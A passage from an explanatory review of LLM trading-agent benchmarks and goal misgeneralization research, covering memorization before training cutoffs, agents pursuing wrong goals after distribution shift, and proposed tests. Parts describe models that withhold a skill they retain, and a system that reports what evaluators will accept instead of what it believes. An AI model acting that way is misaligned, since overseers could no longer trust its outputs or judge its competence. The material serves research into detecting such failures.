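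Each test had only 18 pairs of runs, and the intervals are wide enough that removing the headlines could have lowered the agents' returns by up to 3.4 points. The result therefore does not prove that news was useless to them. It still shows that an agent's stated reasons are a poor guide to where its returns come from, because the agents had given news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. The agents without headlines also lost 0.8 points more in their worst week, but those given the wrong companies' headlines did not, so the content of the news probably had not limited the losses.

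The benchmark tested six models, all small or mid-size. They answered a single prompt at each decision, without tools, and traded only the stocks of very large companies, whose prices adjust to news quickly. An agent with better data, or one trading the stocks of small companies, might do better.

### Remembering prices and profiting from them

A model that has memorized what happened in 2022 does not necessarily use that information when it trades. Wang tested this by running the agent on each period in both named and blind versions. Blind runs replace company names with aliases such as S01 and dates with numbered days, and start every price series at 100. They keep the headlines in the prompt but remove names, well-known products and years. Named runs keep all of this information.

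Across 43 matched pairs, the runs in which agents saw the names returned 1.3 points more than the runs in which they didn't, and had a market slope 0.21 higher. With the names visible, the agents mostly just held more stock. Those runs were no more likely to have a significant alpha, and GPT-5.6 Luna's 20-day forecasts were no better when it saw the names, even though it could recall many of the moves when asked directly.

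Memory seems to matter more around specific events. In a follow-up, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) had agents decide whether to trade shortly before 598 earnings announcements. Given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of the stock's move for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash that was given the company names earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its cutoff and lost 25.5 after it.

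Much of that reversal could reflect the agent's exposure to general pre-announcement returns rather than memory. Buying before every announcement, which requires no memory, earned 71.2 basis points in 2020, 4.1 in 2022 and −32.6 in 2026. Gemini's cutoff lies between 2022 and 2026. Weighted by the number of announcements, this simple rule earned about 38 basis points before the cutoff and lost about 33 after it, a larger drop than the agent's. Wang's finding that the agent's gain appeared only when it could see the names is better evidence for memory.

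### Before and after the training cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, put more weight on memory. They ran five published trading-agent designs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, and compared results from the second and third quarters of 2021 with those from the second half of 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

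The paper describes profits that evaporate after the cutoff, although by these figures the agents kept between 28% and 50% of their returns. Different trading styles can also do well in two periods with the same market rise. In Wang's data, the trend-following rule earned 72% less in 2026 than in 2020, though the market rose in both years. Memorization cannot explain that drop, because the rule is fixed. Li and colleagues did not separate exposure from alpha, so a change in which styles were profitable could explain some of the decline they found.

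Their other experiments test more specifically for memory. GPT-4o and two other models scored over 85% on questions about past prices and market events. When the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators given to the agents, between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. The agents may have been reciting remembered outcomes, but an agent that nearly always recommends buying would also keep its prediction.

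The most direct evidence comes from training models on the test period. Li and colleagues trained two small models on financial data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data they had not seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth. Memory can therefore inflate test results considerably, but this experiment did not measure how much it inflated the five agents' returns.

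Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that scores before and after a cutoff cannot answer that question by themselves. Their argument concerns forecasts of events. Before the cutoff,

measured error = honest error − benefit of memory,

where the honest error is what the model would have made using only legitimate knowledge. After the cutoff, the benefit is zero. Suppose a model's error, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after. Memory may explain the whole gap, or the model may have made better forecasts in the earlier period because its knowledge of the world was fresher. More questions of the same kind will not settle it, because only the difference between the two terms is measurable.

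They also show this in practice by asking five leading models about events after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized any of the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on questions about earlier events, a pattern that auditors usually attribute to memory. GPT-4o's knowledge of companies was about a year out of date in late 2024, which may have hurt the agents in *Profit Mirage* in the same way.

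A comparison model can help estimate the benefit of memory if its training data cannot contain any of the answers and its knowledge goes out of date at a similar rate. If the audited model's error rises by 0.05 and the comparison model's by 0.04, the benefit of memory is about 0.01. Even a faint memory can greatly reduce error. If a model with no memory of the outcome would give a 60% chance to something that then happened, its squared error would be 0.4², or 0.16. If memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. No similar formula links recall to trading profit, because a slightly better forecast may not change any trade.

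A model's knowledge cutoff is often uncertain. *LiveOption* (2026) tested eight models on option trading with data from 2025. Two had cutoffs before 2025, one during 2025 and one in January 2026. The vendors of the other four gave no date. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that a model's knowledge can effectively end months before the date its vendor reports.

### Hiding the companies and splitting the return

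Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, hide the companies' identities so that they don't have to rely on the cutoff. Their benchmark, KTD-Fin, uses the 300 stocks of a leading Chinese index and gives agents only prices and trading volumes. It replaces ticker symbols with aliases and dates with numbered days, including in the results of the agents' own data queries. When the researchers showed the masked data to ten models and asked them to identify the stock, none named the right company more than 3% of the time.

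They then ran ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from January 2024 to April 2026. For each day they split a portfolio's return into three parts: the return common to all the stocks, the return from nine styles such as momentum and volatility, and what remained, which they call selection alpha. These are the totals for five of the agents, in percentage points:

| | Total | Selection | Style | Common |
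|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3 | −0.7 | 29.2 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 16.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9 | −14.9 | 11.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 23.4 | −38.5 | 23.6 | 38.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | 22.0 | 32.1 |

Nine of the ten agents had negative selection alpha, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, was barely above zero. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest return, but the split attributes all of its gain to the market and style. The four agents with the worst selection alpha also traded by far the most. Zhu and colleagues report these contributions without standard errors, so small differences, such as 0.2 versus −0.7, are not meaningful. Losses as large as Kimi-K2.6's are harder to put down to chance.

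Masking changed the agents' written explanations more than their returns. With names visible, one model justified its purchases by calling a company a "liquor leader" or a "defensive utility", although its data contained only prices and volumes. With names hidden, it cited recent returns and volatility. Without any market data, it still traded if it was given ticker symbols, but held only cash if it wasn't. But with its research tools available, its median return over a set of two-month tests was −2.1% with names and −1.8% without. Three other models returned 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more with names, a small advantage given the noise in such short tests.

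Wang and Zhu and colleagues tested different models in two countries, and they agree that exposure explains most of what the agents earned and that the agents' choice of stocks did not reliably add to returns. Both also found that names made little difference to whole-portfolio returns. Li and colleagues agree that the models remember past markets, but they attribute the profits to memory based on a comparison of two half-years that doesn't separate memory from stale knowledge and style. KTD-Fin can't show how much memory adds to returns either, because its long test used only masked data and the agents received no news they could recognise.

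None of the three studies can detect how the market would react to the agent, because its simulated orders don't change the recorded prices and no other trader adapts to it.

### A trader trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents above had never trained on trading, but Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, tested one that had. A language model, Qwen3 235B, read each day's news and company filings and rated them on measures such as how favourable the news was and how much it conflicted. A separate agent then learned to trade by reinforcement learning on data from 2023 and 2024, so it is more like the maze agents than a language model answering prompts.

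Yang trained four versions of the trader. The baseline used only prices and indicators calculated from them. The others added the news ratings, economic measures such as interest rates and expected market volatility, or both. Yang then tested them on the first half of 2025, when new tariffs shook the market, and on the calmer second half. The table shows average Sharpe ratios over five seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds:

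| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.010 ± 0.618 | 0.809 ± 0.333 |
| Prices and news ratings | −0.411 ± 0.690 | 1.001 ± 0.853 |
| Prices and economic measures | −0.007 ± 0.355 | 1.099 ± 0.695 |
| All three | −0.267 ± 0.284 | 1.038 ± 0.424 |

Yang interprets the results to mean that the news ratings contained a valid signal, that the tariff shock made them harmful, and that they became useful again when the market calmed down. The averages fit this interpretation, but no version differed significantly from the baseline in the first half. The news version's 0.42-point shortfall in that half was about one standard error, with five seeds. In the second half, the version with all three inputs had a p-value of 0.49 against the baseline.

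More seeds would not remove the main source of uncertainty, because every run uses the same market history. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1/√0.5, or 1.4. Comparing two versions over the same months cancels some of that noise, but those months still include only one tariff shock and one calm period. The versions also overlap, because the "economic measures" include two ratings of the overall market that the language model produced.

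The claim that the signal was valid is weaker still. Yang chose the prompt for the ratings by trying six versions on data from January 2025, which lies inside the first test period. Each version's score was the average daily rank correlation between predicted and actual returns, divided by the standard deviation of that correlation. The best version scored 0.104. Multiplying by the square root of about 20 trading days gives a t-statistic of roughly 0.5, which is lower than the best of six independent worthless prompts would be expected to reach by luck. The prompt then failed its first test on new data, scoring −0.044 for February, before Yang used it for the trading experiment.

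The paper's abstract reports correlations above 0.15 on held-out data. The matching figures come from the 2023–2024 training period and are correlations divided by their standard deviations. The average correlations were between 0.01 and 0.04. Only one of the four news ratings had a t-statistic above 2, and its value of 2.52 is borderline after a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

Memory may have contributed even to that result. Alibaba released this version of Qwen3 in July 2025, and the prompt included each company's ticker symbol and the date. If the model's training data included how stocks moved in 2023 and 2024, its ratings for those years could have been better than its ratings for later news. The trader would then have learned to rely on a spurious feature. Yang did not run a blind version, which would have tested this.

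The experiment is consistent with a valid signal that failed in a new regime, but it is at least as consistent with a signal that was never there. Yang did not calculate alpha, so it is also unclear how much of any version's return came from market exposure. In the second half of 2025, holding the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.756, well above all four averages.

### Poor forecasts and wrong goals

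These experiments show exposure and memory, not goal misgeneralization, which requires an agent to competently pursue a different goal after training on a correct reward. Wang did not train the models to trade. One could describe Wang's agents as pursuing good news instead of profit, but an agent that aimed at profit and wrongly expected good news to predict returns would have bought the same stocks. Yang's agent did learn from a reward, but its weak results in early 2025 could be noise or lost skill, and they give no sign that it was achieving another goal instead.

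The agents followed instructions well. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or investors were avoiding risk. The average share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points and was lower in all six paired comparisons. Its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9 points. None of the rules Wang tried in that experiment made it better at choosing stocks.

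## Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

A drop in reward does not show whether an agent has lost its skill or is using it to pursue a different goal. Before calling the failure goal misgeneralization, a developer needs evidence that the training reward was correct, that the agent is still competent in the new environment, and that another goal explains its behaviour better than the intended one.

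Checking whether the reward was right can be hard. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although it had been trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the goal of giving informative answers from innocent questions, where that goal and the intended one call for the same answers. But OpenAI had told the people rating the model's answers to put helpfulness first. If they rated harmful advice highly, the reward was wrong and the model learned what it was rewarded for. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

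They require the agent to have been capable of the intended task in the new environment. Their provisional test is whether a little extra training or a better prompt would make it good at the task much faster than learning from scratch would. An agent that fails this test lacks the skill, even if its behaviour looks purposeful.

Langosco and colleagues calculated how probable a path through a 20-by-20 grid would be if the agent were heading for some square, and how probable if it were following a fixed rule that reacts only to what is in front of it. For paths that led to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, a typical path was about eight million times as probable if the agent was heading for a square as if it was following a fixed rule. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the method gave only a 7% chance that the agent had a goal. The researchers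 wrote these paths themselves, so the test shows that the method can work on clear cases. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to change something and watch what the agent does.

### From CoinRun to keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents keeping their skills but pursuing the wrong goal in 2021. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin against the right-hand wall. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past it to the end of the level.

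Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variety reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

Variety helped more slowly in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues first always put the cheese in the top right corner, then placed it at random within a region around that corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

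Running to the end of a level also fits more than one wrong goal. The agent might be trying to move right, or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, produced its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

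In other cases the wrong goal is a useful step toward the right one. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense for the agent to collect every key it could. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

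Shah and colleagues showed that an agent's own success can cause the change in its environment. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields destroyed monsters but earned nothing. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, so shields were valuable. In 200-step episodes, it destroyed the monsters, then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not keep favoring shields, because it had experienced a world without monsters.

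The same thing can happen without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 2021 language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. The examples included questions about the two unknown values before each answer. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher generated the question "What's 6?"

### Why the share of coins collected misleads

The obvious measure of success in CoinRun is how often the agent gets a coin that has been moved. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the usual way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, which might suggest it had learned the task fairly well.

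But many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end. A program that could not see the coin, and chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, collected 55.50% of the coins. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 points is far too large to be chance over so many levels, but it does not show that the agent had learned to pursue the coin. An agent that avoids monsters and lava survives longer and so passes more coins. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

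A better comparison uses the same agent and changes only whether it can see the coin. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had been collecting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it somewhat less often, even when the coin was at the end of every training level, so these agents may have responded weakly to the coin while mostly heading right.

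The choice of baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary method in which the agent explores 50 of the changed levels without reward and forms two hypotheses about what it should seek. A person picks one by looking at two images, and the agent then trains further in the changed levels on its own estimate of the reward. This agent collected 71.70% of the coins, 21% more than the standard agent. Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement because they compare both agents with a random program, which their agent beat by 16.20 percentage points and the standard agent beat by 3.63.

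The agent's goal does seem to have changed, since it turned back for coins it had passed. But the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong. The agent still missed 28% of the coins, and it had trained in the changed levels, so its score does not show what an agent would do when it first encountered them.

### Goals that training cannot separate

Armstrong and colleagues state the general problem compactly. Let R be the intended reward, R′ another reward, and π the agent's policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs when

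in training: π ≈ best policy for R′ ≈ best policy for R

in the new environment: π ≈ best policy for R′, which is not close to the best policy for R.

Shah and colleagues give a numerical example that needs no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights that reproduce the choices of a user, Alice. Her true score for a flight is −1 × price − 5 × stops − 3 if it flies at night. The assistant happens to settle on +1 × price − 5 × stops + 2 if it flies at night. The first three rows below are one of the choices it learned from, and the last two are a new choice added for illustration:

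| | Price | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice, flight 1 | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice, flight 2 | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice, flight 3 | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New choice, flight 1 | 3 | 0 | No | −3 | 3 |
| New choice, flight 2 | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights pick the first flight in the past choice because it is the only one without a stop, and the same is true of the other choice in the training data. But when both flights are non-stop, the assistant books the expensive night flight. Adding one choice between two non-stop flights to the training data could have prevented this, but a thousand more examples with only one non-stop flight would not have.

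Better feedback does not remove the ambiguity either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. For example, developers might reward a weather-reporting system for correct answers about temperature and rainfall, which they can check. A system that reports what it believes and one that predicts what its evaluators will accept can give identical answers to these questions, but they may differ on sunshine, which nobody measured. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce the dishonest system.

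### Training against the largest regret

If a few training levels do distinguish the goals, it matters how much weight training gives them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compared two aims of training. Write V(π, ℓ) for the average reward that policy π earns in level ℓ, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and V*(ℓ) for the most that any policy could earn there. The policy's regret is

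regret(π, ℓ) = V*(ℓ) − V(π, ℓ).

Ordinary training maximizes expected value, the average of V over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training tries to minimize the policy's largest regret in any level. An adversary can be used to choose the levels where the current policy's regret is highest.

A level distinguishes the goals if a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal can lose more than some amount C of the intended reward there. Suppose such levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, that all other levels reward both goals equally well, and that training ends within ε of the best achievable result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that:

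- if α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and earns at least β × C less than the best policy
- minimax regret training always ends with a policy that earns at most ε less than the best one, whatever the mix of levels in deployment.

A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses reward only in the distinguishing levels, and at most 1 in each, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is within the tolerance ε, ordinary training may accept the policy. Under minimax regret, a policy that can see which level it is in could in principle have no regret in any level. A policy within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mix of levels.

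Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 99% of training levels. One policy always runs right, gets every coin at the end and misses all the others. Another looks for the coin but is clumsy, and gets it 95% of the time wherever it is:

| | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs right | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Looks for the coin | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

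Ordinary training selects the policy with the wrong goal, because that policy loses less reward to rare failures than the other loses to clumsiness. Minimax regret training selects the clumsier policy, which looks for the coin. If the coin is elsewhere in 90% of deployment levels, the policy with the wrong goal earns 0.10, while the one that looks for the coin still earns 0.95.

Minimizing regret works better than maximizing the lowest reward. If one level has its coin sealed behind a wall, every policy's lowest reward is zero, so that measure can't distinguish between policies. Regret in that level is also zero, since no policy could have done better, so the adversary chooses a different level.

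The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The adversary must be able to produce the distinguishing levels, the optimization must succeed, and the reward must be correct in those rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. The guarantee is weaker when the policy cannot observe everything about its level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical approximations on three tasks in small mazes. In the first, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share of levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one reached about 10% in the corner and chest tasks and about 1% in the dish task. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so there is no general threshold.

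They compared this with two methods that choose levels by regret. One stores the levels where regret appears highest and trains on them again. The other also makes small edits to the stored levels. When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of levels, every regret-based version learned to go to the cheese. The editing method did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they calculated by solving each maze. It then learned the right goal in all three tasks at every positive share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

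Developers of more complex agents cannot calculate regret exactly. They might estimate the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent has ever achieved there. In the chest task, this estimate made the editing method worse than ordinary training. The agent had seldom done well in levels with few chests, so the estimate for those levels was too low. Its regret there looked small, and the adversary neglected those levels even though they were the ones that mattered.

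The standard versions also failed when none of the original levels distinguished the goals, because their edits could not move the cheese from the corner. When the researchers allowed such edits, the editing method could learn the right goal even then. A maze designer can easily allow these edits, but a designer of simulated markets would first have to think of the relation between stocks that might change.

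### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young tried to predict which goal an agent would have, rather than prevent wrong goals. Their first analysis covered 108 agents. Twelve had trained on a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 had trained on one object and then a second. The researchers tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every possible pair of 24 objects. These objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training. For each pair, the researchers ran 100 mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first.

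They summarized an agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

When A's score is 200 points higher, an agent chooses A about 76% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. That figure is an average over a larger set of about 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in view, and it excludes nearly tied pairs.

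Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on red diamonds that responded more to red than to diamonds. In an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A developer therefore cannot assume that one kind of feature will always dominate.

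Agents kept pursuing early goals after later training. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought blue objects and diamonds, unlike one trained only on red crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young's method, which they call latent policy gradients, explains these effects with a small model of training. Each feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its worth to a target level. If features do not influence one another, the increase divides between the object's features according to how salient they are:

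change in a feature's value = (target − object's current worth) × feature's salience / total salience of the object's features.

For example, let the target be 12, with a salience of 1 for red, 1 for diamond and 2 for cross, and let all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red 6 and diamond 6. A red cross is then already worth 6, so further training on red crosses has to add only 6 more, of which red gets 2 and cross gets 4. The table compares this with other training histories:

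| | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Diamond keeps its value through the second stage, red gains value, and cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. With these values, an agent trained most recently on red crosses would still prefer a red diamond (14) to a red cross (12).

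In the full model, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 settings for all the agents. They measured the model's error by comparing predicted and actual choice frequencies for agents left out of the fitting. The error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assuming that every outcome was equally likely and 0.207 for a version that considered only the last stage of training. A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.155, so order explains little of the overall variation, even though it matters for some pairs of goals.

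When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model also predicted the choices of agents with two, though less accurately. But all the agents were small networks of one design in one kind of maze, with a single seed for each training history. To make such predictions for trading agents, a developer would have to know which features the agents might value, and then train many agents to measure each feature's salience.

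### A skill that training hides

An agent can also stop performing a task without losing the skill or adopting a clear new goal. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models that do this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained a small model on multiple-choice questions labelled A or B so that it responded in one of two ways, about equally often. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob", it did the opposite.

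They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The questions differed only in their label, so the model still had the knowledge it needed, but training had made it respond as Alice nearly every time.

A pattern of errors can be much stronger evidence of skill than a refusal. In another version, the unhelpful response was the letter after the correct one, so the model gave C when the answer was B. A model has to work out the right answer to make this error consistently. Training on one label again lowered accuracy on the other. A developer who looked only at accuracy might mistake such a model for an incompetent one.

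Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which training changes only how often the agent uses each of several fixed policies. Policies that earn less than the best gradually disappear. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start becomes even more common relative to the other. The agent may therefore shift towards one of two goals that are indistinguishable in training, even though the reward never favours it.

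A version of the experiment with dated questions is relevant to the common practice of retraining strategies on recent data. The model began as a mixture of policies, each of which answered questions labelled up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions shifted the model mostly to the policy with the 2025 cutoff, and then training on 2026 questions shifted it to the one with the 2026 cutoff. Each update fixed the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. The researchers had built this behaviour into the model, so the experiment shows that repeated updates can fail in this way, but not how often they would in a model not designed to fail.

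### From decaying anomalies to wrong goals

It is tempting to treat the record of anomalies as evidence that trained agents will pursue wrong goals. Laid out in steps, the argument would be:

1. Researchers selected anomalies because they had worked in past data.
2. Many of the selected correlations later weakened.
3. Training also selects an agent's behaviour because it worked in past environments.
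4. So the correlations that an agent relies on may weaken in a new environment.
5. So the agent will pursue a wrong goal there.

The evidence supports the claim that selected correlations weakened, at least in the United States. But some of the original returns were luck, so the correlations were weaker to begin with than those returns suggested.

Selecting anomalies is only loosely comparable to training agents, since a network is far more complex than a sorting rule, but both favor whatever worked before, regardless of why it worked.

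An agent's correlations may therefore weaken, but we can't use the market record to estimate how often or by how much. Cheaper trading and competition among investors probably caused much of the decline in anomaly returns, and neither exists in a maze. In CoinRun, the link between the coin and the right-hand end of the level disappeared as soon as the researchers moved the coin.

The final step does not follow. A fixed rule such as momentum has no goal, and an agent may have used the weakened correlation only to navigate or forecast. The conclusion follows only if the agent identified its goal by the correlated feature and kept its other abilities. Evidence for that has to come from experiments on agents.

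Shah and colleagues use a less demanding standard for having a goal. Their definition depends only on behaviour, and they accept a flight-booking rule with three weights as an example of goal misgeneralization. By that standard, a momentum strategy could have the goal of holding past winners. But it held past winners just as successfully after its returns fell as before, so the decay still shows only that the same behaviour became less profitable.

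### A trading agent that would count

A trading agent could provide real evidence of a wrong goal. Suppose developers train one in a simulator and reward it each month for its alpha, correctly calculated. During training the market rises by 1% a month, and stocks that move strongly with the market also happen to have positive alpha. Later the market falls by 1% a month and the alphas change sign:

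| | Slope on the market | Alpha in training | Alpha later | Total return later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-slope stocks | 1.5 | 0.4% | −0.4% | −1.9% |
| Low-slope stocks | 0.5 | −0.4% | 0.4% | −0.1% |

In training, an agent that seeks alpha and an agent that seeks market exposure both buy the high-slope stocks and earn the same reward. The second agent has learned a wrong goal only if the reward is true alpha. If the developers had instead rewarded returns above the market's, a slope of 1.5 would have earned the agent an extra 0.5% a month from exposure alone, and by seeking exposure it would be doing what they had mistakenly rewarded.

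Now suppose the agent goes on buying high-slope stocks after the change and earns negative alpha. That alone does not show that it wants exposure. It may still be seeking alpha but forecasting it from slope, a feature that has become misleading, like feature B in the earlier two-feature example. Both explanations predict the same purchases, so the developers have to intervene:

| | Seeks exposure | Seeks alpha but forecasts it from slope | Has lost its skill |
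|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Buys high-slope stocks | Buys high-slope stocks | Shows no steady preference |
| Replace its forecasts with the true alphas | Still buys high-slope stocks | Switches to low-slope stocks | Does not switch reliably |
| Remove high-slope stocks and allow borrowing | Borrows to restore its exposure | Sees no reason to borrow | Has no consistent response |
| Retrain briefly on alpha after the change | Learns quickly | Learns quickly | Learns about as slowly as a new agent |

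Replacing the forecasts is the most informative of these tests if the agent uses them. The developers should first check, under the original conditions, that changing a forecast changes the agent's trades. If it doesn't, the agent may be making its real forecasts elsewhere in its network, and its ignoring the replacement wouldn't be evidence about its goal. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent illustrates the problem. It continued to follow its partner even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving. It may have had the wrong goal, or it may never have learned to use that information because its partner had always been right.

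If an agent borrows to regain the exposure it used to get from certain stocks, that is some evidence of competence. An agent that had only learned to pick those stocks could not replace the exposure once they were gone. If the agent finds yet another way when the developers block borrowing, its behavior is hard to explain as habit. The developers would need to see this across several training seeds, since one agent could behave this way by chance.

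It is harder to tell a wrong goal from a bad forecast in a classifier. Shah and colleagues describe a system that was meant to detect skin cancer but relied on the rulers that often appear in photographs of malignant growths. They interpret this as goal misgeneralization, with detecting rulers as the goal. Because the system's only action is to give a forecast, developers cannot correct the forecast and then watch what the system does. They can do this with a trading agent, which acts after it forecasts.

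Researchers could run these tests most easily in a simulator, where they know every stock's true alpha. In a real market, a year of returns gives only a very imprecise estimate of alpha, but they could still estimate the portfolio's exposure from its holdings.

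## Designing an out-of-distribution test that would convince

Replacing a trading agent's forecasts, or any similar test, is convincing only if the developers decide beforehand which results would count against the agent. Otherwise they can explain away almost any result. A sound test has seven steps:

1. Freeze the strategy.
2. List the rival explanations of its success.
3. Choose changes in the environment for which those explanations predict different results.
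4. Write down the expected result, allowing for normal shrinkage.
5. Fix the number of environments and runs.
6. Score competence and goal separately.
7. Report every trial.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, followed most of these steps with small agents searching for a red ball on a 7-by-7 grid that they could only partly see. Agents with a memory succeeded on 84% of test maps and agents without one on 59%, so memory seemed to add 25 percentage points. But the agents with a memory also had about four times as many parameters and could count their steps. Counting was useful because each attempt ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time.

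Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained agents without a memory that were the same size as the others and received the step number as an input. The plan, written before this training began, was to credit memory only if the agents with a memory still led by at least 15 points. On 64 new maps, which Reveron-Fonseca used only after finalizing the analysis, they led by 3.3 points. That lead was statistically significant, so without the 15-point threshold it could have been mistaken for confirmation. Erasing the memory at every step lowered the original agents' score by 28 points, and telling them the time restored 24 of those, which showed that they had mostly used their memory to keep track of time.

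### Freezing the strategy and listing its rivals

The claim being tested determines what to freeze. Developers who claim that one trained agent is reliable should freeze that agent. If they claim that a training method produces reliable agents, they should freeze the method and use it to train several new agents. For a market anomaly, the frozen description includes the sorting rule, the eligible stocks, the holding period and the assumed trading costs.

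An agent built on a language model has many more settings. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) asks researchers to record the exact model version, full prompt, randomness settings and treatment of unusable answers. Vaccaro also simulated anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented the result as robust.

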